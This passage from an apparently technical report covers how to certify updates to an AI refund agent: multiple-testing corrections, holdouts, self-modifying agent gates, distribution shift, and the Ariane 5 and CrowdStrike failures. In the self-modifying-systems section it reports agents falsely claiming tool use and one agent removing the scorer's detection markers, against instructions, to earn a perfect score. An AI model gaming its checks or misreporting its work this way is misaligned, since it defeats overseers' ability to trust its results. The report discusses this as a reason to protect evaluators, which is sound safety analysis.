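| Up to 200, stopping at the third pass | 1.3 million | 17 | 171 |
| 200, each depending on all earlier answers | 2²⁰⁰ | 142 | 1,416 |

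More detailed feedback loosens the bound far more. If developers see which of the 100,000 requests a candidate failed, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of failures, and the worst-case bound for the next candidate is about 50%. But developers can hardly fix an agent without seeing its failures. The simplest solution is to split the log at random, as the Seldonian algorithms do. Developers study one half freely, and the company tests only the final candidate on the other half. The bound is then 3/50,000, or 6 per 100,000, which is lower than the bound corrected for 200 fixed candidates.

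The second half has to stay unseen, which is difficult. For example, the developers of Kicker, the health assistant from the section on replay, kept 13 attack cases out of each update loop. But according to *Safe Personal RSI*, they already knew these kinds of cases from building the benchmark and had reused them in exploratory work.

### Backtest overfitting in finance

Investors have long faced this problem, because anyone with a computer can test thousands of trading strategies on the same past prices. Testing a strategy on past prices is called backtesting. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu, 2014) calculates how much historical data a given number of trials requires.

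They measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a risk-free investment divided by the standard deviation of that return. Over *y* years, the measured annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*y*. The best of many worthless strategies can therefore look very good. The minimum backtest length is the number of years needed to keep the expected Sharpe ratio of the best of *N* worthless strategies down to a chosen level *S*. It is less than

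2 ln *N* / *S*²

For a Sharpe ratio of 1, which many investors would find attractive, five years of data are enough to test only about 45 independent strategies. For 200 strategies, this formula gives an upper limit of 10.6 years on the data needed, and the more exact version gives about 7.6 years. Variations on one strategy tend to succeed or fail together, so the effective number of trials is usually smaller than the number tested. But Bailey and colleagues complain that analysts rarely report how many strategies they tested, which leaves investors unable to judge a backtest.

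Later results suggest that the problem is serious in practice. Wiecki and colleagues (2016), in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, compared the backtests of 888 strategies with at least six months of later performance. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later one, and the gap between backtested and later performance was larger for strategies whose developers had run more backtests. Some of this gap may come from changes in the markets rather than overfitting. But the link with the number of backtests is a good reason for the refund company to record every candidate it replays and to put the total in its certificate.

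### The reusable holdout

The sealed half of a split log provides only one clean test. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that allows such a holdout set to be used many times. Developers don't access the sealed data directly. They submit each candidate to Thresholdout, which compares its average scores on the open and sealed data. If the two scores are close, the algorithm reports only that they are close. If they differ, the candidate has overfitted, and the developers receive a score with random noise added.

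The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much any single record can influence a published result. If no single request has much influence on the answers, developers can't tailor a candidate to the requests in the sealed half. The guarantee covers a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted candidates grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats the limit on overfitted candidates as a weakness and proposes a method that covers a wider range of hypotheses.

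Dwork and colleagues showed the danger using artificial data with random labels, where no classifier can be right more than half the time. When they used an ordinary holdout set to help choose variables, the resulting classifier appeared to be 63% accurate on that set, an error that Thresholdout prevented.

The method suits the refund company's overall success rate much better than its rate of wrongful payments. Differential privacy is designed to hide the effect of any single request, but a single failed request is enough to mean that a replay is not clean.

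### Public test sets held up better than expected

Thousands of researchers have tuned their machine-learning models on the same few test sets. Judging by the worst case of 2²⁰⁰, this should have made those benchmarks useless long ago. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for two popular image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy on the new sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

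However, models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and the gaps between models were larger on the new images. If years of reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one test set and the organisers rank them on another. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

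One explanation is that researchers build only a tiny fraction of the candidates included in the worst case, and the ones they build are fairly similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) notes that image models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing many of them is more like testing a few.

Findings about language models are more mixed. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared scores on a public set of problems with scores on newly written ones of similar difficulty. Some families of models did up to 8 points worse on the new problems, while many leading models showed little difference. The drops probably come from public questions ending up in training data rather than from repeated testing. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27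 variants on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. A company that publishes only its best variant's score benefits from luck, just as an investor does by running many backtests and reporting only the best one.

Every ImageNet model kept roughly its place in the ranking on new images, which is reassuring if the refund company only wants to know which of two agents is better. But a certificate gives a failure rate, and every model's error rate was more than 10 points higher on the new images than on the old test set.

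### Systems that modify themselves

A system that proposes and adopts its own changes can test far more of them than a human team can, and each change it accepts affects which ones it proposes next. Researchers have tried three kinds of rule for deciding which changes to accept.

#### Proof of benefit

The machine described in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) can rewrite any part of its code, even the part that searches for proofs, but it must first prove that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that waiting is not worthwhile. This is why Schmidhuber calls the chosen rewrite globally optimal.

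This rule has no multiple testing problem, because a sound proof system can't prove a false theorem from true axioms, however many rewrites the program checks. The guarantee depends on the axioms being true, and they describe the hardware, the initial code, the rewards and the environment. For the refund agent, they would have to include true statements about how customers behave. The program must also reject any improvement whose benefit it can't prove with the time and memory it has.

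The Gödel machine is a theoretical design, so there are no experiments to judge it by. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, explain why proof is difficult for current agents. The effect of giving a coding agent another, seemingly helpful tool depends on how its language model was trained, and a tool that helps one agent may confuse another.

#### Benchmark scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent, which proposes and implements a change to its own code. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Agents with high scores and few descendants are more likely to become parents of the next versions. This helps the search escape dead ends, and Sakana AI reports that some low-scoring ancestors led to later breakthroughs.

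After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20%, and 30.7% on the Polyglot benchmark, up from 14.2%. Luck can't explain gains of this size. If 80 identical agents each had a 20% success rate on 200 tasks, the best would score about 27% on average. The improvements also carried over to other language models, and changes selected on Python tasks helped with other programming languages.

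These results are good evidence that the search found better agents, but the method doesn't guarantee anything about any particular change. Its key assumption, as Zhang and colleagues state, is that a higher benchmark score means better coding and therefore a better ability to self-improve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides the search with a measure covering all of an agent's descendants.

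Some agents raised their scores without improving. Sakana AI asked the system to reduce a fault in which agents falsely reported running tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the scoring program used to detect the fault, although its instructions forbade this. A correction for multiple testing would not have caught this, because the measured improvement was far too large to be luck.

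#### An error budget for all accepted changes

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test and limit the total risk over the system's lifetime. The user chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement. Before each test, the system freezes the candidate and reserves part of δ. One possible schedule gives the *k*-th test an error probability of

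α*ₖ* = δ / (*k*(*k* + 1))

With δ at 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the 200th about 1 in 800,000. These amounts never add up to more than 5%, so by the union bound the chance of adopting even one bad candidate is at most 5%. Each candidate can depend on all earlier results because its test uses evidence collected after the candidate is frozen, so there is no need to count 2²⁰⁰ possibilities.

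Collecting new evidence takes a long time, however. Suppose the refund company applied the schedule to its zero-failure test and replayed 100,000 new requests for each attempt. If the 200th attempt had no failures, the bound would be 13.6 failures per 100,000 requests, compared with 142 if the company kept reusing the old log. But 200 attempts would need 20 million new requests, which is 20 months of traffic.

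Wu and colleagues also allow a system to draw fresh random samples from a fixed pool. The certificate then covers only performance on that pool. For the refund company, the pool would be the log, and the company could check performance on it directly by replaying all of it.

##### Stopping at any time

Testers are tempted to look at results as they come in and stop when the new version is ahead. With an ordinary test, each look gives the new version another chance to pass by luck. An anytime-valid test keeps its stated error rate no matter how often they look.

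One such test works like a series of bets on the new version. It starts with a stake of 1 and runs both versions on each new case. It multiplies the stake by 1 + λ if only the new version is right and by 1 − λ if only the old one is, where λ is a fraction fixed beforehand. If the new version is no better, the stake is not expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The company can therefore approve the change as soon as the stake reaches 1/α.

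With λ = 0.5 and an error probability of 2.5%, the stake must reach 40, which takes ten wins in a row. On the 200th attempt, the stake must reach 804,000, which takes 34 wins in a row. Each loss halves the stake, so a slightly better candidate may need very many cases.

##### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues first tested the method on a small numerical problem where they knew the true value of every setting. In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 proposals each, a quick check on eight cases accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The error budget kept out all harmful changes and gave slightly better final performance, but needed about nine times as many comparisons as the quick check. Giving every test a 5% error rate, with no lifetime budget, also kept out all harmful changes and needed fewer comparisons than the error budget.

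In a second set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with a bad adoption from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the adoptions it prevented were of changes with no effect, and the system improved less in all four settings. This is weak support for using the budget, at least where a useless change does little harm.

Wu and colleagues also ran the method on two candidate changes to a real image classifier. The first gained 11.9 percentage points on the confirmation sample and passed. The second had gained 0.4 points in development, but the gain vanished on the confirmation sample, so the gate rejected it. Two attempts are too few to check a lifetime error rate. They have stopped counting some of their earlier reported acceptances as certified, because the published bounds did not support them.

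Sengupta built a similar gate into a larger system, with a schedule that has no fixed end. He found that a natural-looking version of the formula would have used 1.69 times the allowed budget without anyone noticing. The gate accepted no edits in its one test run, so the score of 36 came from an unchanged agent. A round of testing took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for the rest of the system, and Sengupta switched the gate off in the full experiments.

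##### When the gate stops approving anything

A shrinking error allowance makes each test harder to pass. Wu and colleagues prove that if each test can provide only a limited amount of evidence, the system will accept only a finite number of changes, even if it keeps finding real improvements.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, find a different limit. Their gate requires a minimum gain on tasks that the current agent fails and limits change on tasks that it already handles, which addresses the negative flips described earlier. The gate cautiously counts the whole permitted change as a loss. Suppose it permits an average change of 1 percentage point on the tasks already handled, and measurement error adds another point. Once the agent succeeds on about 98% of tasks, the gate can't approve any further improvement, even a real one.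 That success rate would be too low for a company that wants wrongful payments below 1 in 10,000. Cai and colleagues propose a second rule that measures each candidate's actual losses and can approve improvements above this ceiling.

Relaxing the gate can let small losses accumulate. Wu and colleagues credit Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) with studying "bio-creep" in medical software, where each update only has to be about as good as the last. If the refund company accepts a loss of 0.1 percentage points per update, it could lose 2 points over 20 updates even if every update passes the test. Comparing each candidate with the original agent as well would reveal the decline.

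##### The assumptions behind the budget

The budget limits errors about one average score, so a certificate can be valid even if the update causes serious negative flips. Wu and colleagues also assume that no change can alter the evaluator, the sealed data or the record of the budget. The agent that removed its fault markers shows why this assumption has to be enforced.

The fresh evidence must also come from the inputs the new version will receive. Cai and colleagues require new reference data after every adoption, because the updated agent succeeds and fails on different tasks. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) calls for continual validation because both the inputs and the evaluator can drift. Sengupta tries to allow for this in his gate by requiring a larger gain when an edit shifts the distribution of scores. He leaves as an open conjecture whether the error guarantee still holds when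 the system's own changes alter the data used to judge it.

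## Inputs that the history does not contain

The checks described so far all rely on requests that customers have already sent. The new agent will handle later requests, and some of those will be unlike anything in the log. The value of a past check depends on how those requests differ from the logged ones.

Suppose the refund company meets three surprises in one month.

- *A new request from the same distribution.* A customer writes that a neighbour's goat ate the parcel. The log contains no goats, but odd stories arrive every month, and a longer log might have included this one.
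- *A change in how often known requests occur.* After a strike at the courier, claims for lost parcels rise from 5% of requests to 20%. Each claim looks like the ones in the log.
- *A request outside the support of the history.* The company starts selling in Japan, and amounts arrive in yen. The log could not have contained such a request, however long it was, because the company had no Japanese customers.

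The strike and the Japanese launch are examples of distribution shift, which is any difference between the distribution of inputs a system was checked on and the distribution it receives later. The goat is not an example, because the distribution hasn't changed. The table shows how the three possible meanings of "verified" apply to each case.

| | Goat | Strike | Yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean replay | No guarantee | Holds for exact repeats of logged requests, if the agent's output doesn't vary | No guarantee |
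| Bounded failure rate | Holds | Holds after a correction for the new mix | No guarantee |
| Proved property | Holds if the proof covers the request | Holds if the proof covers the request | Holds if the proof covers the request |

The log can't show whether an unfamiliar request is a rare draw from the old distribution or comes from outside it, because neither kind appears in the log. A request involving a goat might just be rare, while one involving yen might arrive because the company has entered a new market. To tell them apart, someone has to know about the new market.

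### How much novelty to expect

If the distribution stays the same, the company can estimate how many of next month's requests will be of a type that the log doesn't contain. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, needs only a count of the types that occur exactly once:

share of future requests of unseen types ≈ (types that occur exactly once) / (requests in the log)

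If 2,000 request types each occur exactly once among 100,000 logged requests, about 2% of future requests will be of types that are not in the log. At 1,000,000 requests a month, that is about 20,000.

Of the 100,000 requests in the log, 2,000 are the only ones of their type, so a request removed at random has a 2% chance of having no match among the remaining 99,999. The next customer's request relates to the full log in almost the same way as the removed request does to the rest, so it also has about a 2% chance of being a type the log does not contain.

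The estimate is fairly precise. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that its average squared error is at most about 0.62/*n* for a large sample of *n* independent requests, whatever the distribution. For 100,000 requests, the typical error is therefore at most 0.25 percentage points. Their more detailed formula also uses the number of types that occur exactly twice. If there are 600, the typical error is about 0.06 percentage points.

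An error of 0.25 points matters more when few requests are new. If no type occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, but up to a few thousand requests a month could still be new. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can get the proportion right for every distribution, so the company can't use an estimate of zero to rule out rare new requests. Near-duplicates can also produce a false zero. For example, if every customer sends each complaint twice, nothing in the log occurs exactly once.

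#### What counts as a type

The estimate depends on how the company defines a type. If only identically worded requests count as the same type, nearly every request occurs once and the estimate is close to 100%. If the only types are "lost", "broken" and "unwanted", the estimate is zero.

*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) replaces types with distances. A request counts as new if no logged request lies within a chosen distance of it, and the estimate is the share of logged requests that have no other logged request within that distance. The refund company could measure the distance between the messages' embedding vectors, but it would still have to choose the cutoff.

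#### Novelty is not failure

The Good–Turing estimate is calculated from the log alone, so it is the same for every agent the company might release. An agent that refuses all unfamiliar requests would make no wrongful payments on the 20,000 new ones, but the program from the start of the report, which memorises the log and pays everything else, would pay every false claim among them.

If nobody tuned the agent on the log, a clean replay gives some evidence of how it handles new types of request. Each of the 2,000 one-off requests was unlike the rest of the log, and the agent handled them all correctly. The zero-failure bound of 3 per 100,000 therefore also covers unseen types, as long as they come from the same distribution.

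That argument fails if developers repaired the agent until it passed every logged case, because the one-off requests were no longer new to it. The Good–Turing estimate then gives a weaker limit. If the agent treats all requests of one type alike and handles every logged type correctly, it can fail only on unseen types, so its failure rate is at most about 2%. *STADS* (2018) makes a similar argument for fuzzers, programs that automatically generate many test inputs. If a fuzzer has found no error, the estimated chance that its next input will show new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance that that input will expose an error. This applies only to errors triggered by inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

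Even this limit depends on how types are defined. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that one input can expose an error while another of the same type does not. An agent might handle thousands of claims about broken vases correctly and then pay $9,000 for a vase that cost $90, because the customer left out the decimal point in "90.00".

### When the mix of requests changes

If the company knows how the mix of requests will change, it can reweight the replay results. Each logged case gets a weight equal to its share of future requests divided by its share of the log.

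Suppose the log contains 95,000 claims for damaged goods and 5,000 for lost parcels, and the new agent makes 10 wrongful payments in each group. That is 20 per 100,000 requests, or 200 a month at a million requests a month. If the strike raises lost parcels from 5% of requests to 20%, each lost-parcel case gets a weight of 0.20/0.05, or 4, and each damage case gets 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. The weighted total is 10 × 4 + 10 × 0.84, or about 48 per 100,000, so the company should expect about 480 wrongful payments a month from the same agent.

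The bound from a clean replay can also be corrected for the new mix. The failure rate under the new mix is at most the old rate multiplied by the largest weight. If the replay had been clean, the limit of 30 wrongful payments a month would rise to 4 × 30, or 120. A clean log provides less evidence about the new mix than about the old one because only 5,000 of its cases are lost parcels.

#### Overlapping support

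The log contains no requests in yen, so reweighting can't help with them, just as it couldn't help with approvals that the old agent never made. Reweighting works only if everything that can occur in the future could also have occurred in the past. In practice, the log also needs enough examples of each kind of request. If it contained 10 claims of a kind that will make up 10% of future requests, each would have a weight of 1,000, and the corrected limit would be 30,000 wrongful payments a month.

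#### Whether the right answer stays the same

Reweighting also assumes that the correct decision on a given request doesn't change, only how often the request occurs. The strike could easily violate this assumption, which researchers call covariate shift. If the strike delays parcels instead of losing them, many customers who claim a refund will receive the goods a week later. The claims look the same as before, but more of them lead to wrongful payments, and the forecast of 480 a month is too low.

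*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) explains why data often can't settle whether the covariate shift assumption holds, meaning that each input has the same correct answer in the old and new data. When the number of possible inputs is far larger than the number of samples, as with free-text requests, the same input rarely occurs in both datasets. Without a shared input, the old correct answer can't be compared with the new one, so any pattern of answers is consistent with covariate shift.

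Reweighting can backfire when developers use it to train a new classifier. In constructed pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, reweighting greatly improves the classifier on one task and makes it much worse on the other.

### An error bound under shift

The best-known theoretical result on this problem limits how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on old. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider rules that give a yes-or-no answer, such as "pay" or "refuse", and belong to a class of rules fixed in advance. With a chosen confidence, every rule in the class satisfies

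ε_new ≤ ε_old + *d*/2 + *s* + λ

where the terms have these meanings.

- ε_old and ε_new are the rule's error rates on old and new requests.
- *d* is the divergence between the old and new requests. Take any two rules in the class and compare how often they disagree on old requests with how often they disagree on new ones. The largest such difference, over all pairs of rules, is *d*/2.
- *s* allows for estimating *d* from samples, and shrinks as they grow.
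- λ is the error rate on old requests plus the error rate on new requests of the single rule for which this sum is smallest.

The proof compares the company's agent with that best single rule. The agent's error rate on new requests is at most the rule's error rate on them plus the rate at which the two disagree on them. This disagreement rate is at most *d*/2 higher on new requests than on old ones. On old requests, the two can disagree only when at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates on those requests. The agent's error rate on new requests is therefore at most ε_old + *d*/2 + λ, where ε_old is the agent's error rate on old requests and λ is the sum of the best rule's error rates on old and new requests.

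The log supplies ε_old. To estimate *d*, the company also needs a sample of new requests, but not the right answers to them. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell old requests from new ones. If the best classifier of the appropriate kind does no better than chance, the divergence is small. If it is wrong 48% of the time on each set, *d*/2 is 1 − 0.48 − 0.48, or 4 percentage points.

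#### The term that past data cannot supply

Calculating λ requires knowing the right answers to some new requests. Suppose every order in the log without a delivery scan was a lost parcel, so paying was correct. The company then switches to a courier whose drivers often forget to scan, and most parcels without a scan have arrived. If such orders make up 3% of requests before and after the switch, and customers write the same messages as before, the divergence can be zero. But any single rule decides those orders wrongly under one courier or the other, so λ is about 3%.

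An agent that performed perfectly on the replayed log could then make close to 30,000 wrongful payments a month. Reviewing a few hundred orders delivered by the new courier would probably reveal this problem, but replaying ten times as many requests from the old courier would not.

Ben-David and colleagues proved that, without labelled examples from the new data, no learning algorithm can guarantee success based on a small divergence alone, or a small λ alone, even under covariate shift. In one of their examples, the old and new inputs alternate closely along a line, and every old input has the answer 0 while every new one has the answer 1. The two sets of inputs look almost the same, and covariate shift holds because they share no points. Yet a simple threshold rule fitted to the old data is wrong on nearly all the new data. The example is contrived, but it shows that the assumptions don't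 rule out such a case.

#### Why the bound is no use for rare failures

Even with a known λ, the bound is far too loose to certify a low failure rate. The sampling term *s* depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the rules in the class are. For rules that compare a weighted sum of nine features with a threshold, the VC dimension is 10. With 100,000 old requests, 100,000 new requests and 95% confidence, this makes *s* about 20 percentage points. A language model is far more flexible than these rules, so *s* would be much larger.

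The bound therefore can't support a claim of 1 wrongful payment in 10,000 requests. It is more useful for identifying what the company has to check, including whether the requests look different and whether the right answers have changed.

### When the change itself alters the inputs

The strike would have happened whichever agent the company used, but releasing a new agent can itself change what customers send. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces a mathematical treatment of such effects to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, in which the distribution of the data depends on the model in use.

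A replay estimates the new agent's failure rate on the distribution of requests that arrive while the old agent is in service. The company needs the new agent's failure rate on the distribution of requests that arrive once it replaces the old one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this failure rate performative risk. No log from before the release contains a sample from the second distribution.

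*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to people it expects to default. The higher payments make default more likely, so the lender's records seem to confirm the prediction. If a new model offered the same people cheaper loans, some who would have defaulted would repay, and the old records would overstate the risk. A change can therefore turn out better than the history suggests, as well as worse.

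Suppose the refund company receives 10,000 false claims a month. The old agent pays 1% of them and the new one would pay 3%, so the estimate from the log is 300 wrongful payments a month. But if the higher success rate doubles the number of false claims, there will be 600.

#### New uses and new tools

When a new agent can do more than the old one, users send it requests that the old one never received. If the old agent could only approve or refuse refunds, customers had little reason to ask it for an exchange or a partial credit. Once the new agent offers these, a large share of the requests it receives may be of kinds that the log doesn't contain.

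Adding a tool creates new inputs even if customers behave as before, because the agent has to interpret the tool's results. If the new agent can read the courier's tracking page, its inputs will include error messages, foreign place names and contradictory entries that the old agent never received.

In OpenAI's simulations, changes in what users wrote caused only fairly small errors, but the models were successive versions of one chat product. Williams and colleagues warn that if a new ability creates a rare danger, even sampling more of the risky old conversations won't reveal it when those conversations don't make the model use that ability.

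#### People who look for failures

Attackers who profit from a system's failures will stop using methods that no longer work and look for others. Replaying past attacks can check that a new version resists the methods tried against the old one, but not the ones they turn to next. Their requests aren't random draws from any fixed distribution, so a bound on the failure rate doesn't limit how often they will succeed.

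For this part of the traffic, the company needs to know whether any input an attacker could find and send will cause a wrongful payment. It can hire people to search for such an input before the release, or prove that no input can cause certain payments.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

A guidance subsystem with a good record on Ariane 4 failed on the faster Ariane 5, in the accident mentioned earlier under proven-in-use arguments. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's official report, gives enough detail to ask which checks would have found the fault.

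The subsystem measured the rocket's position and movement. Part of its software aligned the instruments before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could quickly restart a countdown that was interrupted late. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but the feature stayed, apparently because people thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

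One line of the alignment software converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that could overflow in such conversions. They protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They believed the other three had either a physical limit or a large margin of safety.

Horizontal velocity built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after ignition began, the number exceeded the limit and the backup guidance unit shut down. The active unit ran the same software and failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up.

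#### Would more replay have caught it?

Engineers would not have found the fault however many Ariane 4 flights they replayed. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the number could not reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight. A regression test would not have revealed the fault either, since the software behaved exactly as it had before.

Testing the guidance unit with Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have exposed the fault. Engineers could have fed simulated acceleration signals into the real unit on the ground while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. They didn't run this test because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. The full flight simulations did follow the Ariane 5 trajectory, but they used software that simulated the guidance units. After the accident, investigators ran the guidance software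 in a simulation with the actual flight data, and it failed in the same way.

The history did not include the trajectory, but the engineers knew what it would be because they had planned it. Similarly, the refund company could write several hundred test requests in yen before launching in Japan.

The Inquiry Board also recommended that engineers list every assumption the software makes about the values it receives, and compare each one with the conditions in which the software will run. This check needs no test flight, real or simulated. A note that horizontal velocity had to stay below a certain value would have given engineers a reason to look up Ariane 5's figure.

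### CrowdStrike's Channel File 291

CrowdStrike sells security software, called a sensor, that runs on its customers' computers and receives frequent configuration files describing suspicious behaviour to look for. On 19 July 2024, a new version of one of these files, Channel File 291, crashed Windows machines around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had put more than 8 million of them into a restart loop, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

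According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault had been in the sensor since February, when the company added a way to detect attacks that abuse communication between programs. The definition of this feature listed 21 fields that a configuration file could match against, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. This did no harm while the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor then never looked for a 21st value.

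One of the two additions to the file on 19 July put a specific criterion in the 21st field. The next time Windows reported communication between programs, the sensor tried to read a missing 21st value, read memory beyond the end of its list, and crashed the machine. A separate program had checked the additions beforehand, but it assumed the sensor would supply 21 values.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the company's reasons for releasing the file: the new type of detection had passed a stress test in March, the checking program had approved the additions, and four earlier additions had performed as expected. Four successes would be weak evidence even if the contents of each addition were drawn at random, since the zero-failure bound for four cases is 53%. Engineers chose the contents, however, and all four additions had a wildcard in the 21st field.

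#### Would more replay have caught it?

Running more of CrowdStrike's old configuration files through the sensor would not have revealed the fault, because none of them made the sensor read a 21st value. The 12 automated test cases had the same gap, because every configuration written for them also used a wildcard for that value.

But the candidate change was the new file, and the history already covered the activity that triggered the crash. If CrowdStrike had loaded the file into a real sensor and replayed ordinary recorded activity, the sensor would very probably have crashed at the first report of communication between programs. A replay gate of the kind described earlier, which always runs the candidate itself, would therefore have had a good chance of catching the fault. CrowdStrike now tests every new addition this way, whereas before it relied on testing the first of each type.

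Several simpler checks would also have worked. Each time engineers build the software, CrowdStrike now compares the number of fields in the definition with the number the sensor supplies. This would have found the mismatch in February without any recorded data. The company also added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and tests that put a specific criterion in every field. It now sends files to a small group of machines first, which would have limited the damage.

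Testing Ariane 5 required inputs that the history could not contain. CrowdStrike already had suitable inputs but never ran the new file on them. Collecting a longer log would not have prevented either failure.

### The reply that most requests are ordinary

Defenders of historical testing can reply that these cases are unusual. The Good–Turing estimate is that 98% of next month's requests will be of types already in the log.

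This is a good argument about common failures. If the new agent mishandles 1 in 100 claims for broken goods, a replay of 100,000 requests will almost certainly reveal it, and the result will very likely still apply next month. Most faulty releases at an ordinary company are probably of this kind, so skipping the replay because it can't find every fault would be a mistake.

The argument is much weaker when a few failures cause most of the loss. Suppose common wrongful payments cost $40 each, and a clean replay indicates at most 30 a month, or $1,200. Suppose also that one request in 10 million has an unusual combination of currency, voucher and order history that makes the agent pay out $1 million. That will happen about once in ten months, for an average loss of $100,000 a month, but the log has only a 1% chance of containing such a request. Even if the company is right that 98% of its requests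 are familiar, its estimate could leave out nearly all of its expected loss.

Similarity to past inputs also does not reliably show that a new input is safe. The guidance software that failed on Ariane 5 was nearly the same as Ariane 4's, and the harmful addition to Channel File 291 used a field that earlier additions had left as a wildcard. In both cases, a single unfamiliar value was enough to cause the failure.

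The refund company can reduce the risk by writing tests for everything it knows will be new, such as currencies, tools and kinds of order. It can't write tests for combinations that nobody has thought of, but it can limit the losses they cause, for example by having a separate program reject any refund larger than the price of the order. The company may be able to check whether that program works for every possible request by analyzing its code, without any log.

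## Proving a property for every input

A program that caps every refund at the price of the order needs only a few lines of ordinary code. An engineer can prove what it does with every possible request, including kinds that are not in the log.

### How a solver searches for a counterexample

Let *t* be the order total and *r* the refund that the agent has approved, both in dollars. The program pays the smaller of the two:

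pay = min(*r*, *t*)

The specification is "never pay more than the order total", so pay ≤ *t* must hold for every *r* and *t*. To check this, the engineer uses a solver to look for an input where pay > *t*. A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, and reports when none exist.

The solver works through cases instead of individual values. If *r* ≤ *t*, the program pays *r*, so a counterexample would need *r* > *t*, which contradicts the case. If *r* > *t*, the program pays *t*, so a counterexample would need *t* > *t*, which is impossible. These two cases cover every pair of amounts, so the property holds for all of them. Amounts of up to $1 million in whole cents form 10¹⁶ pairs, which a computer would need almost four months to test at a billion pairs a second.

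Now suppose the company decides to round small refunds up to $5, and an engineer rewrites the rule as

pay = max(5, min(*r*, *t*))

If every order in the log cost at least $10, all 100,000 requests replay without an overpayment. But the solver finds a counterexample, such as *t* = 3 and *r* = 3, where the program pays $5 for a $3 order. Applying the cap last, as min(*t*, max(*r*, 5)), fixes the fault, and the solver then finds no counterexample.

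A replay can also catch faults that the solver misses. Suppose a new agent sends its refusals to the program as refunds of $0. The corrected rule then pays $5 to every refused customer whose order cost at least $5. The payment never exceeds the order total, so the program still meets its specification, but the first refusal in a replay would reveal the fault.

#### What the missing counterexample proves

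After a clean replay, there could still be up to 30 overpayments a month. The proof rules them out, however unusual the request and however often an attacker tries. But it covers only one property of one program. For example, a customer who requests a refund twice can receive the full price twice, because each payment is within the limit. To prevent that, the specification would have to limit the total refunded on each order.

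The proof also treats *r* and *t* as numbers without a currency. If the order record stores a total of 9,000 in yen and the payment system treats amounts as dollars, the program will allow a $9,000 refund on an order worth about $60.

The solver must use the same arithmetic as the real computer. Ariane 5 was destroyed because a valid number did not fit into 16 bits. A proof about ordinary whole numbers, which have no size limit, would have missed this fault.

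Larger programs have branches and loops. CBMC, a checker for C programs, combines every path through the program, up to a chosen bound, into a single formula for a solver. One of CBMC's developers explains in an interview published by ETAPS, a European group of software conferences, that this makes a proof much more likely than examining paths one by one, but takes more memory. If the bound is ten repetitions of a loop over the items in an order, the result covers orders with up to ten items. It covers every order only if the checker also shows that the loop can't run an eleventh time.

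### Proving that two versions agree

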